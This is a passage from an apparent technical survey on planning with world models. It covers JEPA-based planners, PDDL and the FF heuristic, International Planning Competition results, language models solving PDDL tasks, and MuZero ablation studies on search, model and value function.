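More recent work compares planners more directly. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) presents a compact, 15-million-parameter world model trained from raw images. Planning with it is up to 48 times faster than with models built on large pretrained networks. Other researchers have adopted it as a standard test bed, usually with CEM and an objective based on distance to a goal image.

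*Skill-JEPA* (2026) compares four samplers on the same trained models, each with 9,000 model evaluations per plan. When the samplers chose among learned skills instead of raw actions, on a two-joint arm with goals 80 steps away, CEM succeeded 69% of the time and a variant called iCEM 6%. Predictive Sampling, which takes the best of its initial samples without refining them, succeeded 76% of the time. Neither a better model nor more computation explains these differences.

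Averaged over goal distances, planning with skills beat planning with raw actions in 15 of 16 combinations of task and planner. In a two-room navigation task, using skills narrowed the gap between the best and worst planners from 40 points to 17. The skills play a role that resembles that of a policy prior.

Changes to model training can have effects just as large. *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (2026) keeps CEM's settings fixed and changes how the model learns. Success on Push-T rose from 9.1% to 77.2% when the scenes varied in appearance, but only from 72.2% to 87.5% when they all looked the same. The encoder changed in both cases, so the improvement may come from better predictions, a better measure of distance to the goal, or both.

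Two papers give reason to take that second possibility seriously. In *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note that the distance between features may not track task success. They improved planning with several optimisers by reshaping the features. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) leaves four trained models unchanged and argues that they already encode information that the usual distance cost does not use. Its evidence comes from one navigation environment, with one training run per model.

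Some researchers replace the distance with a learned test of success. In a ball-catching experiment in *DWM* (2026), both world models have the same CEM budget, but each has its own success predictor, trained on labelled outcomes, so the objective again changes with the model.

### Which swaps were clean

| Comparison | Held fixed | Varied on purpose | Changed as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen and colleagues, 104 tasks | Learning method, MPPI settings | Task | Model, value function, policy prior, reward |
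| Hansen and colleagues, agent size | Training data, planner | Number of parameters | Every learned part |
| Hansen and colleagues, penalty | Trained networks, tasks | Planner's scoring rule | Nothing |
| Zhou and colleagues, five models | CEM, data, goal pictures | World model | Features used in the cost |
| Zhou and colleagues, amount of data | CEM, encoder, cost | Predictor's training data | Nothing |
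| Zhou and colleagues, CEM or gradient descent | Model, cost | Optimiser | Nothing |
| *V-JEPA 2*, comparison with Cosmos | CEM, robot, goal pictures | World model | Features used in the cost, number of samples |
| *Skill-JEPA*, four samplers | Models, evaluation budget | Planner | Nothing |
| *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* | CEM settings | Model training | Features used in the cost |
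| *DWM* | CEM budget | World model | Success predictor |
| *TACTIC* | Model, MPPI | Terminal value | Nothing |

The evidence here supports the attribution claim better than the MuZero evidence did. Zhou and colleagues turned a planner that nearly always failed at Push-T into one that nearly always succeeded, by improving only its predictor. But the claim is also that other parts don't account for such differences, and the tests with fixed models contradict that. In those tests, changing the optimiser alone could eliminate most of a planner's successes.

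All the clean tests also compare better and worse systems within the same tasks, so they measure how well a planner performs in a domain its developers had already prepared by choosing the action space, the goals and the planning horizon. Zhu's formal account takes the reward as given, but Zhu calls reward design an important engineering problem in itself. When goals are given as pictures, whoever chooses the pictures takes on much of that work. *V-JEPA 2* names pick-and-place without intermediate pictures as a task that would require planning over longer horizons, where prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible plans grows exponentially.

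## Planning programs that read a domain file

DINO-WM plans without rewards, a value function or a policy prior, but its developers still trained its predictor and chose its settings for each environment. Domain-independent planners need even less preparation because they read the world model and the goal from text files and compute their own search guidance without training. If replacing only the world model can change what a planner can do, it should do so with these planners.

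### A delivery domain in PDDL

The file format goes back to STRIPS, a planner that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson built at the Stanford Research Institute in 1971. In STRIPS, a state s is the set of facts that are currently true. Each action a has preconditions, an add list of facts that it makes true, and a delete list of facts that it makes false. The planner may use a when s contains all its preconditions, and the next state is

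Result(s, a) = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a)

Drew McDermott and colleagues created the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) in 1998, mainly for the first International Planning Competition. A planning task in PDDL has two files. The domain file lists the types of object, the predicates (templates for facts) and the actions. This is a complete domain file for a small delivery business:

```pddl
(define (domain delivery)
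  (:requirements :strips :typing)
  (:types truck package city)
  (:predicates (at-truck ?t - truck ?c - city)
               (at-pack ?p - package ?c - city)
               (in ?p - package ?t - truck)
               (road ?x - city ?y - city))
  (:action drive
    :parameters (?t - truck ?x - city ?y - city)
    :precondition (and (at-truck ?t ?x) (road ?x ?y))
    :effect (and (at-truck ?t ?y) (not (at-truck ?t ?x))))
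  (:action load
    :parameters (?p - package ?t - truck ?c - city)
    :precondition (and (at-truck ?t ?c) (at-pack ?p ?c))
    :effect (and (in ?p ?t) (not (at-pack ?p ?c))))
  (:action unload
    :parameters (?p - package ?t - truck ?c - city)
    :precondition (and (at-truck ?t ?c) (in ?p ?t))
    :effect (and (at-pack ?p ?c) (not (in ?p ?t)))))
```

Names that begin with a question mark are variables, and the effects marked `not` form the delete list. The problem file adds the objects, the initial state and the goal. Here the cities a, b and c lie in a row, the truck is in the middle, and a package has to go from a to c:

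```pddl
(define (problem one-package)
  (:domain delivery)
  (:objects t1 - truck  p1 - package  a b c - city)
  (:init (at-truck t1 b) (at-pack p1 a)
         (road a b) (road b a) (road b c) (road c b))
  (:goal (at-pack p1 c)))
```

The domain file is the world model, and the goal is the objective. The planner receives nothing else about deliveries. In the 2026 numeric track of the International Planning Competition, each planner runs from a script that takes only the domain file, the problem file and a name for the output file. Entrants don't see the test domains before the evaluation. The English words in the files don't help a classical planner, since it would find the same plan if someone replaced `truck` and `drive` with random strings.

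Not every competition entrant has worked from the domain file alone. Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues (2026) inspected the source code of SGPlan, which competed in 2008, and confirmed in *Planner Museum* that it relied on knowledge of specific domains.

### Computing a heuristic from the file

Blind search is enough for one package. With 3 trucks, 10 packages and 20 cities, however, there are about 3 × 10^17 states, so the planner needs a heuristic. FF, a planner that Hoffmann and Nebel (2011), in *The FF Planning System*, describe, computes one by ignoring all delete lists. The next state then becomes

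Result⁺(s, a) = s ∪ add(a)

and facts never stop being true. *The Fast Downward Planning System* (2011) describes the same simplification as letting each state variable hold several values at once. A truck that drives from b to a is then in both cities.

FF solves this easier problem in two phases. First it applies every possible action in rounds until the goal appears:

| Round | Actions that add new facts | New facts |
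|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | Truck at b, package at a |
| 1 | Drive b to a, drive b to c | Truck at a, truck at c |
| 2 | Load at a | Package in truck |
| 3 | Unload at b, unload at c | Package at b, **package at c** |

Then it works backwards from the goal and keeps only the actions needed to reach it. Unloading at c requires the truck at c and the package in the truck. Loading at a requires the truck at a. The relaxed plan has four actions (two drives, a load and an unload), so the heuristic value is 4. The shortest real plan has five, because the truck has to drive back from a to b before going on to c.

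Finding the shortest relaxed plan is computationally hard, as *Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works* (2011) explains, so FF uses a relaxed plan it can find quickly.

FF uses these values in a version of hill-climbing. From the current state, it searches breadth-first until it finds a state with a lower value, moves there and repeats. In the example, driving to a and driving to c both lead to states with a value of 4, so searching one step ahead doesn't show which direction is right. FF finds the right direction by searching two steps ahead, because driving to a and then loading the package leads to a state with a value of 3. The values then fall to 2, 1 and 0 as the truck drives to b, drives to c and unloads.

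The relaxed plan also narrows the choice of actions. Once the package is in the truck at a, the relaxed plan begins with the drive to b, so FF doesn't try unloading the package there at a.

If the relaxed problem has no solution, neither does the real one, so *The Metric-FF Planning System* (2011) assigns such states an infinite value and drops them from the search. But the relaxed problem can have a solution when the real one has none. Suppose each drive uses up one can of fuel and the truck has only one can. The real task is impossible because it needs three drives, but the relaxed truck never uses up its can, so the heuristic value is still 4.

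The same heuristic works outside standard laboratory puzzles. *SAP Speaks PDDL* (2014) applied it off the shelf to business processes, using a model that came from software engineering. The simplification is just as crude there, since a relaxed plan can archive a customer's quote at the start and still carry out all the steps that require an unarchived quote.

When FF is given a new domain file, its heuristic changes too, but FF computes the new heuristic from the model by a fixed rule, without games, demonstrations or tuning. This makes domain-independent planning the strongest case for the view that the model sets a planner's reach. MuZero also got a new value function for each game, but only after long training.

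### What differs when every planner has the same model

Lequen and colleagues ran 29 successful planners from 1998 to 2023 on modern computers, giving all of them the same tasks from 42 domains and 30 minutes for each task. Each row of this table shows a planner that solved more tasks than any earlier one:

| Planner | Competition | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| BlackBox 2 | 1998 | 42 |
| FF | 2000 | 537 |
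| LAMA | 2008 | 644 |
| LAMA, new version | 2011 | 781 |
| Mercury | 2014 | 819 |
| Saarplan | 2018 | 926 |
| Levitron | 2023 | 953 |

Coverage rose more than twentyfold even though the models were exact and did not change. The researchers had scaled the tasks to challenge modern planners, which probably exaggerates how badly the oldest ones did. Even so, FF in 2000 solved nearly 500 more tasks than BlackBox 2, and better models can't explain the difference.

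None of the 29 planners comes first in more than 17 of the 42 domains, even counting ties. In the Scanalyzer domain, hardly any planner solves more than 20 of the 30 tasks, but System R, a planner from 2000 that tries to achieve one goal at a time, solves them all. In a satellite-scheduling domain, SimPlanner, from 2002, solves roughly twice as many tasks as recent planners.

*The 2023 International Planning Competition* (Taitler, Alford and colleagues, 2024) reports similar results. In the satisficing track, any valid plan counts, and a solved task scores the cost of a reference plan divided by the cost of the planner's best plan, so lower-cost plans earn more. The organisers also ran LAMA as a baseline.

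| Domain | Scorpion Maidu (joint winner) | LAMA | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding | 6.8 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| Labyrinth | 0.0 | 1.0 | 14.1 |
| Quantum circuit layout | 19.6 | 17.9 | 19.7 |
| Recharging robots | 13.9 | 13.2 | 14.0 |
| Ricochet Robots | 11.4 | 9.8 | 15.3 |
| Rubik's Cube | 14.2 | 12.2 | 14.2 |
| Slitherlink | 6.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Total | 71.9 | 68.8 | 93.0 |

The planner with the best score in Labyrinth scored only 33.6 overall, less than half the winner's total. Choosing the best planner for each domain would have earned 93.0 points, 29% more than the winner. DecStar won the agile track, which rewards speed, without being the best in any domain, and no competitor scored higher than LAMA.

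Planners have different strengths, so many teams submit portfolios, which run several planners in turn or choose among them based on features of the task. Teams described 25 of the 65 entries in the classical tracks as portfolios, including the winner of the track for optimal plans. *Novelty Heuristics, Multi-Queue Search, and Portfolios for Numeric Planning* (2024) reports that no single configuration is best in every numeric domain. Heidelberg University's *Count Downward*, which competed in 2026, also includes portfolios. Researchers would have little reason to build portfolios if any competent planner could succeed given an exact model.

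Portfolios also make it harder to credit individual planners. Taitler and colleagues note that a portfolio of planners A and B can beat A even if A produces most of the portfolio's results.

Learned guidance has not clearly improved on guidance computed from the file. In the 2023 learning track, entrants could train on about 100 easy tasks in each of ten domains, and the organisers tested them on 90 new tasks per domain. The winner, GOFAI, scored 508.5 out of 900. LAMA, which used no learning, scored 517.6, and a portfolio that the organisers ran without learning scored 574.1.

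### Hand-written guidance

The second and third competitions, in 2000 and 2002, also included planners with hand-written guidance for each domain. In the delivery domain, for instance, a programmer might forbid unloading a package anywhere but at its destination. Long and Fox (2011), in *The 3rd International Planning Competition*, report these results for 2002:

| Planner | Guidance | Tasks attempted | Tasks solved |
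|---|---|---|---|
| TLPlan | Hand-written | 894 | 894 |
| SHOP2 | Hand-written | 904 | 899 |
| TALPlanner | Hand-written | 610 | 610 |
| LPG | Automatic | 428 | 372 |
| MIPS | Automatic | 508 | 331 |
| FF | Automatic | 284 | 237 |

The planners with hand-written guidance could also attempt about 400 larger tasks, which the organisers considered too hard for automatic planners. FF, an automatic planner, tried 76 of these and solved 70.

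On the smaller tasks that both groups were given, hand-written guidance made planning consistently faster but did not consistently produce better plans. For tasks with simple action durations, LPG's plans were better than TLPlan's. Long and Fox also find it puzzling that TLPlan was faster than FF in several domains where the usual hand-written rules seem to rule out no more states than an FF-style heuristic does. Part of TLPlan's advantage may therefore not come from domain knowledge.

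In one satellite domain, hand-written guidance made a large difference. The stated goals were nearly trivial, such as pointing each satellite at a given target, but the files also specified an objective of maximising the data collected. FF achieved the stated goals with short plans that collected no data. TLPlan and SHOP2 collected far more because their programmers had understood that the task was about collecting data. All three planners were given the objective, but FF's search was not built to pursue it.

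Long and Fox wanted to compare the effort that went into the hand-written guidance but found no useful way to quantify it. Teams had about two months to study the domains, write rules and test them, and at least one competitor said the results would have been much worse with less time. The comparison therefore shows that people can extend a planner's reach without changing its model, but not whether doing so takes less work than improving the automatic planner.

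### Equivalent files and missing features

Planners can perform very differently on two files that describe the same domain. Slitherlink is a puzzle about drawing a single loop on a grid. Its 2023 domain file included negative goals, meaning facts that must be false at the end. The organisers also provided an equivalent version that a program had rewritten to use only positive goals. Very few planners solved any task in the original version, but planners did much better on the rewritten one. The predictions were the same in both files, so a planner's reach also depends on how the model is written.

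Other domains don't fit classical PDDL, which assumes that every fact is known, every action has one certain outcome, and states contain no numbers. The competitions have separate tracks for most of these domains, with their own languages and largely different planners.

PDDL 2.1 added time and numbers in 2002. A number can grow without limit, so a numeric task can have infinitely many states, and a planner needs a new version of its heuristic. Metric-FF extends the idea of ignoring delete lists to numbers. No competitor beat the baseline in the 2023 numeric satisficing track, although in one sailing domain the baseline solved no tasks and a competitor got as far as the 14th.

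The competition uses another language, RDDL, for problems that involve chance. The 2023 probabilistic track had tasks such as heating buildings, flying drones and recommending products, with up to 40,000 possible actions at a step. Of 29 registered teams, four qualified and only one submitted a planner that the organisers could evaluate. That planner, DiSProD, came first in 18 of the 40 tasks. The two baselines came first in 15 and 10, with some ties.

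When information is hidden, a planner must keep track of what each agent knows, including what it knows about the others. The International Epistemic Planning Competition, a new track for 2026, introduced the language EPDDL for this purpose. Until then, most such planners used their own languages, so researchers couldn't easily compare them.

Even an expressive format can make a domain hard. Settlers, a domain from 2002, resembles a computer game where players gather resources and construct buildings. PDDL has no convenient way to name an object that is created during a plan, so the file had to list spare names in advance. Most planners then generated every action for every possible use of every name. Together, the automatic planners solved only 6 of the 20 tasks.

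### Unfamiliar games and Atari without training

General game playing applies the same idea to games with opponents. In a competition that Stanford University researchers began in 2005, each program receives the rules of an unfamiliar game in a formal language shortly before play starts. CadiaPlayer, from Reykjavik University, won in 2007, 2008 and 2012 with Monte Carlo tree search. It estimated the value of moves by simulating games to the end, so its estimates, like FF's heuristic, came from the rules. The format favours games that a short file can describe exactly. A program can also win the competition without playing any game as well as a program built for that game.

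Width-based search can work without a domain file, using a simulator that just returns the next state. Its simplest form, IW(1), keeps a new state only if it contains a fact that no earlier state in the search contained. This test is too strict for the delivery problem. IW(1) keeps the state where the truck has loaded the package at a, because the package being in the truck is a new fact. It then discards the state where the truck has returned to b, because it has already seen the truck at b and the package in the truck. IW(2) keeps a state if it contains a new pair of facts. "Truck at b and package in truck" is a new pair, so IW(2) keeps that state and finds the five-step plan.

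IW(1) is appealing because it limits the size of the search. An Atari console has 128 bytes of memory, and each byte can take 256 values, so there are 32,768 possible facts about single bytes. IW(1) keeps at most that many states, however large the game.

Nir Lipovetzky, Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner reported in 2015 that IW(1) performed about as well as UCT, a standard Monte Carlo tree search, across 54 Atari games. Neither method had a learned value function or policy. Only the simulator and its rewards had to change from game to game, which is better evidence for portability than MuZero's results, since MuZero needed new training each time. But the simulator was exact, and the planner could return to an earlier state after seeing the result of an action, which a robot in a real kitchen can't do.

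### Language models as planners

Language models can attempt the same tasks without a separate search program. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave several models the domain and problem files as text, along with two solved examples from other domains. The researchers generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 learning track and checked every plan with a validation program. In a second test, they replaced all names in the files with random strings.

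| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack | 23 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile | 21 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (lifts) | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers | 31 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner | 30 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport | 33 | 30 | 34 |
| Total of 360 | 234 | 245 | 231 |

Among OpenAI's models, GPT-3.5 solved none of these tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. When the names were random, GPT-4.1 solved none and GPT-5 solved 152, so both relied partly on the names' meanings. Every model received the same domain files, so the improvement came from the system that read them.

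The gap between the language models and the classical planners is smaller than the totals suggest. The researchers also ran DecStar and LAMA, and choosing the best of the three classical planners in each domain would have solved 253 tasks, more than Gemini 3.1 Pro. The classical planners ran on a single processor core with 8 GiB of memory and typically took seconds per task, while the language models needed large clusters of specialised chips.

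Gemini's training may also have helped. In its written reasoning, Gemini often identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport when random names left only their structure to go on. It never identified the other four domains, but in those it solved only seven fewer tasks with random names than with the original ones, so memory of familiar puzzles can't account for all of its success.

Language models can also write heuristics for classical planners. In an earlier paper by the same team, *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2025), they wrote Python heuristics that solved more tasks from the 2023 learning track than FF's heuristic did. This approach can improve the guidance alone, leaving the world model and the search unchanged. *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) uses Rust for both the heuristic and the task. Its tasks are programs that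 return successor states, like the maze and the jugs in the opening example, and some of them have no encoding in existing planning languages. The language model writes the heuristic once, and an ordinary search then runs without the language model.

Writing the files is the remaining manual step, and the evidence that language models can do it is thinner. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, tested six language models on goals that video-game testers had written in informal English. All six translated more than 92% correctly, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 96%. But the models translated only goals, for domains that already had a PDDL description. The researchers work for the company Filuta AI and used test cases from its field.

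A whole generated domain file is harder to check. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) introduces a benchmark that uses a planner to verify that generated files can be executed. A file can pass such a test and still be wrong. If a language model left out the delete effect of `drive` in the delivery domain, a planner would return a valid-looking plan of four actions: drive from b to a, load, drive from b to c, unload. The real truck could not carry out the third action because it would still be at a.

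## Experiments that alter the search, the model or the value function

Faults in MuZero are harder to locate than a missing effect in a domain file, which a person can find by reading the file. A single training process produces MuZero's model, value function and policy prior, and nobody can read any of them directly. Researchers have therefore changed one component of a MuZero agent at a time, for instance by replacing the learned model with the real game or the tree search with a cruder search.

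### Search in training and in play

The broadest of these studies, *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020), is now six years old and covers only MuZero. It used eight tasks: the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, a small imitation of Ms. Pacman called Minipacman, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 9×9 Go, and three simulated control tasks. The control tasks are swinging up a double pendulum (Acrobot), making a two-dimensional "cheetah" run, and making a humanoid stand.

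The researchers first tuned MuZero for each domain. It ran 10 simulations per move in Minipacman and 150 in Go, and used a different kind of dynamics network in Sokoban. The study is therefore weak evidence about portability, but it allows careful comparisons within each task.

MuZero uses its search to set the policy network's targets, to generate training data and to choose the trained agent's moves. Hamrick and colleagues trained versions that searched for only some of these purposes. They scaled the scores so that an untrained network gets 0 and the full MuZero gets 100.

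| Task | Search for data only | Search for targets only | Search for both, none in play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 27.7 | −0.1 | 32.6 |
| 9×9 Go | 34.5 | 48.8 | 55.5 |
| Humanoid | 86.2 | 77.3 | 87.7 |
| Sokoban | 0.0 | 69.4 | 88.1 |
| Ms. Pacman | 57.7 | 46.0 | 92.5 |
| Cheetah | 75.7 | 88.8 | 94.8 |
| Minipacman | 104.9 | 67.6 | 96.8 |
| Hero | 109.4 | 91.9 | 100.3 |
| Median | 66.7 | 68.5 | 90.3 |

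A version that looked only one step ahead had a median score of 46.7, but it still used a learned model for that step, so it wasn't a model-free baseline. Search during training raised the median to 90.3, and adding search during play raised it to 100.

Sokoban and Acrobot show how much the training procedure can matter. The Sokoban agent scored 0 when search was used only to choose its training moves, and 88.1 when search also set its targets. In Acrobot, using search only to set targets achieved nothing. Every version used the same world model design, except that the one-step agent's model trained on a single step instead of five. But each version trained its own model on its own data, so the model may have improved too.

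Shallow search was usually enough to produce these gains. In most tasks, training with a tree two steps deep worked about as well as training with one of unlimited depth, and even in Sokoban and Go a depth of two gave reasonable results. Deeper trees helped in Go, Sokoban, Acrobot and Ms. Pacman but hurt performance in Minipacman. The number of simulations mattered in every task, although too many often reduced the score.

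### A perfect model with unreliable values

Swapping parts after training gives a cleaner comparison because the other networks stay the same. Hamrick and colleagues replaced the learned model with the real game simulator in every task except Go. With 25, 125 or 625 simulations per move, the median gain over the normal agent was only about 2 percentage points. With the learned model and 625 simulations, median performance was 4.7 points below the normal agent's, possibly because model errors built up along deeper branches.

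Ms. Pacman was an exception, since its score more than doubled with the simulator and 625 simulations. Part of this gain may be unfair, because the simulator tracks when the ghosts will stop being edible, which the agent can't work out from the four frames it sees.

The researchers also replaced the tree search with a breadth-first search that ignored the policy prior. It passed the highest value it found back up the tree, instead of an average as in MuZero, and chose the action with the highest value. Performance collapsed with both the simulator and the learned model. Sokoban has five actions, so five simulations can try each action once. The simulator predicts all five resulting positions exactly, so the value function is the only learned part that can mislead the agent. Yet with five simulations in the simulator, the agent did substantially worse than when it followed its policy network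 without search.

Hamrick and colleagues attribute this to the value function's training data. MuZero seldom makes moves that its policy rates as bad, so the value function was trained on few of the positions that follow them. Suppose a good plan is worth 8 points and the value function estimates it correctly. Four bad plans are worth 2 points each, but their estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 6. Each bad plan then has a 16% chance of looking better than the good one. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one looks better is 50% with four bad plans and 98% with 24. An unguided search can therefore make worse choices as it examines more plans, even with a perfect model.

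MuZero's usual search limits this damage because the policy prior directs few simulations to the bad moves. But the mismatch can persist during training. *TD-M(PC)²* describes how a planner may never visit a state that its value function overrates, and so never collect the experience that would correct the error. An agent that simply followed its value function would visit that state and collect that experience.

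### New mazes for an old value function

Minipacman allowed a more direct test of the sufficiency claim. Hamrick and colleagues trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones, some from the same generator and others of a different design. Search with the learned model improved performance very slightly up to 125 simulations, but with more simulations performance fell sharply.

The simulator gave the planner a perfect model of each new maze. Search then helped more, especially for agents trained on few mazes. But scores levelled off far below those of agents trained directly on the test mazes, and had started to fall by 3,125 simulations. The perfect model thus extended the planner's reach somewhat, but the policy and value function had still been learned on the training mazes. Hamrick and colleagues add that if these did generalise to new settings, it's unclear whether the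 agent would still need a model to generalise.

AlphaZero has the same difficulty when its environment changes. Tamassia and Böhmer (2025), in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, trained agents in an 8 × 8 maze with two walls, then moved the holes in the walls. The search had an exact model of the new maze, but the networks had been trained on the old one.

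They give the example of a door that was open in training and is now closed. Bumping into it carries no penalty, so only discounting lowers the value of the square in front of it. Suppose the network assigns that square a value of 0.9, a detour is worth 0.5 and the discount is 0.95. A simulated path that bumps into the door n times before the network evaluates it is worth 0.95^n × 0.9, which falls below the value of the detour after 12 bumps.

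Tamassia and Böhmer's solution leaves the model and the networks alone and changes the search in three ways:

- it always follows the branch that currently looks best, which makes the tree deeper;
- it keeps the useful part of the tree after each real move;
- it cuts off any branch that returns to a state already on the path.

Each change alone gave only modest benefits, but together they made the agent nearly optimal even with few simulations. In these mazes, the exact model became much more useful once the search relied less on outdated values. The mazes have only 64 squares, so it is unclear how well the method would work in larger domains.

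### Where the learned model goes wrong

The value function isn't the only part that is unreliable away from familiar play. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, where the task is to balance a pole on a moving cart, 30 on Lunar Lander and 20 on Breakout. They tested each learned model by taking a sequence of h actions and comparing its predicted rewards r̂ with the real rewards r:

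error = | Σ (k = 0 to h−1) γ^k·(r_k − r̂_k) |

The value function plays no part in this formula, so any error comes from the world model.

On sequences of moves the agent chose itself, the error was close to zero over one or two steps and grew with length, even though no sequence was longer than the 5 or 10 steps used in training. The researchers then tried every possible short sequence, such as all 256 eight-move sequences in Cart Pole. The less likely the agent was to take a sequence, the worse the model predicted its rewards.

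Models from early in training also evaluated the same agent's later behaviour inaccurately, with large errors in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. If a better policy doesn't score higher under the current model, searching more deeply in that model won't find it.

He and colleagues next examined how these errors affect planning. They removed the value network and estimated the value of each new node with random play inside the model. They then combined either the learned model or the real game with either MuZero's policy prior or a uniform prior that treats all actions alike. This table combines their results with those of Hamrick and colleagues, whose unguided search was breadth-first:

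| Model | Source of values | Search guided by the policy prior | Unguided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | Value network (Hamrick and colleagues) | Normal MuZero; 4.7 points worse at 625 simulations | Collapses |
| True | Value network (Hamrick and colleagues) | About 2 points better than normal MuZero | Collapses |
| Learned | Random play (He and colleagues) | Beats the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout | Works to some degree in Cart Pole, fails in Lunar Lander and Breakout |
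| True | Random play (He and colleagues) | Much better than the learned model in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander | Better than the learned model in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander |

The experiments by He and colleagues partly support the claim that the world model sets a planner's reach. In Lunar Lander, replacing only the model greatly changed what the planner could do. But removing the prior that guided the search also had a large effect, making a useful search with the learned model fail completely. In Breakout, removing the prior hurt performance at least as much with the real game as with the learned model.

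The two studies seem to disagree about the value of a perfect model because they used it in different conditions. A good policy prior keeps the search among actions for which the learned model is fairly accurate. In Cart Pole, He and colleagues confirmed that prediction errors were smaller along the paths searched with the prior than along those searched without it. A value network also shortens the paths, so errors accumulate over fewer steps. Hamrick and colleagues used both a policy prior and a value network, which left less error for a perfect model to correct.

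Removing the value network may also exaggerate the harm from model errors. In Lunar Lander, random rollouts could run for up to 128 steps inside a model trained on 10-step sequences. The failures show that the model can't support search with such long random rollouts, but a normal MuZero doesn't use them.

A perfect model with unguided search came closest to being sufficient in Cart Pole. Two actions and a limit of 16 steps allow only 65,536 sequences, and when the planner used the real game as its model, the disadvantage of having no prior shrank quickly as simulations increased. The perfect model didn't help in the breadth-first experiments because the search relied on the value network's bad estimates of what came after its last step.

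### What MuZero's internal states contain

These results raise the question of how MuZero plays so well with such an unreliable model. Guei and colleagues investigated this by training it with a decoder, an additional network that turns MuZero's internal states back into pictures of the game. Agents with and without the decoder played about equally well overall.

In Go and Gomoku, the decoded boards stayed accurate for the first few predicted moves but were blurry by the 20th. In the Atari games, small moving objects such as the ghosts in Ms. Pacman blurred or vanished sooner. In Breakout, the decoder failed to draw the ball even from states that involved no prediction, yet the agent still averaged 359 points, compared with 383 for an agent without a decoder. The internal state presumably held some information about the ball that the decoder missed, so the decoded images may understate how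 much information the model holds.

One Gomoku search tree contained moves onto occupied points and moves made after the game was over, and the decoder produced blurry boards for these states. In one branch, White completed five in a row after Black had already won, but the value estimate still favoured Black. Over 500 games, the value estimates stayed accurate for about 10 moves past the end of the game.

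Averaging provides further protection. If the true value of an action is μ and each estimate has an error δ, the average of n estimates is

μ + (δ_1 + … + δ_n)/n

In Go, the estimates were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so their average was much more accurate than a single estimate. In Pong, the errors stayed within a narrow range, but averaging made no significant difference, perhaps because most of the errors had the same sign. Guei and colleagues argue that tree search still converges on the best action if the average error approaches zero, but they infer from the measured trends that it does and don't prove it. The breadth-first search in the earlier experiment lacked the protection of averaging because it kept the highest estimate, which is often the most overestimated one.

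### The tasks that need search in play

A defender of planning can object that the medians obscure the tasks where planning matters most. In the study by Hamrick and colleagues, search during play raised the share of Go games won against a strong amateur program from 40% to 72%, and the Acrobot score from 203 to 620. In Sokoban, where the gain looks small, it cut the share of unsolved puzzles from 15% to 3%. The researchers suggest that many popular benchmarks don't fully test an agent's ability to reason ahead.

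The objection is a sound defence of using search during play, and it fits the finding by MuZero's developers that play in full-size Go improved with longer thinking time. But it doesn't show that the model is responsible for the benefit, because the comparison switches the whole search on or off, and the search uses the model, the value function and the policy prior together. The swap experiments that could have separated their effects did not include Go.

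Results on Acrobot provide some direct evidence that the model limits the planner. Hamrick and colleagues retrained several versions of their agent to reconstruct observations as well, which made the model slightly more accurate. The overall pattern of results didn't change, but the Acrobot agent that used search only to compute training targets now earned some reward, having previously earned none. This suggests that a poor model had limited its performance. However, the additional task also shaped the internal states that the policy and value networks read, so changes in those networks' outputs may have contributed to the improvement.

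### Newer agents

Recent experiments on robot-control agents have mostly kept the learned model and changed the planner. In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke (2026) replaced the planner in trained TD-MPC2 agents. The new planner takes five plans from the policy network and improves each with one step of gradient ascent. It needs 15 model evaluations per decision, compared with 9,216 for the original, though calculating gradients adds computation. It also penalises plans for which the value networks' estimates differ, as did the modified planner that TD-MPC2's developers had tried.

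Across 24 tasks, this planner could outperform the original, and did best with agents that had a stronger policy network. With DINO-WM, gradient descent had done far worse than sampling. One likely reason the results differ is that DINO-WM has no policy to supply a good first plan.

How much search a model needs also varies widely. *How Much Planning Is Enough?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) kept several trained world models fixed and cut the number of plans each planner tested, while checking that success stayed within a set tolerance. The reduced budgets ranged from 3.3% to 80% of the original. In Reacher, a task with a two-joint arm, LeWorldModel needed 80%. INTACT, an agent that also learns to propose actions directly, needed 3.3%, and its success rose from 85% to 100% with the smaller search. The two agents also have different models, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of proposing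 actions. But INTACT's model stayed the same when its search was cut, so its improvement shows that the original search was too large for it.

A better world model can't extend the reach of an agent that doesn't consult it. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) tested language-model agents that could choose to consult a world model before acting. Many were reluctant to use it even when it would have improved their predictions.

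In other systems, the candidate plans lead to results too similar for the choice between them to matter. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Test-Time Search Help World Action Models?*, studied Cosmos Policy, a robot agent built on a video model, in simulated kitchen tasks. At each of 263 moments, the agent proposed eight candidate actions. The researchers tried each action twice, each time letting a fixed policy finish the task. At 82% of these moments, all eight candidates led to the same outcome.

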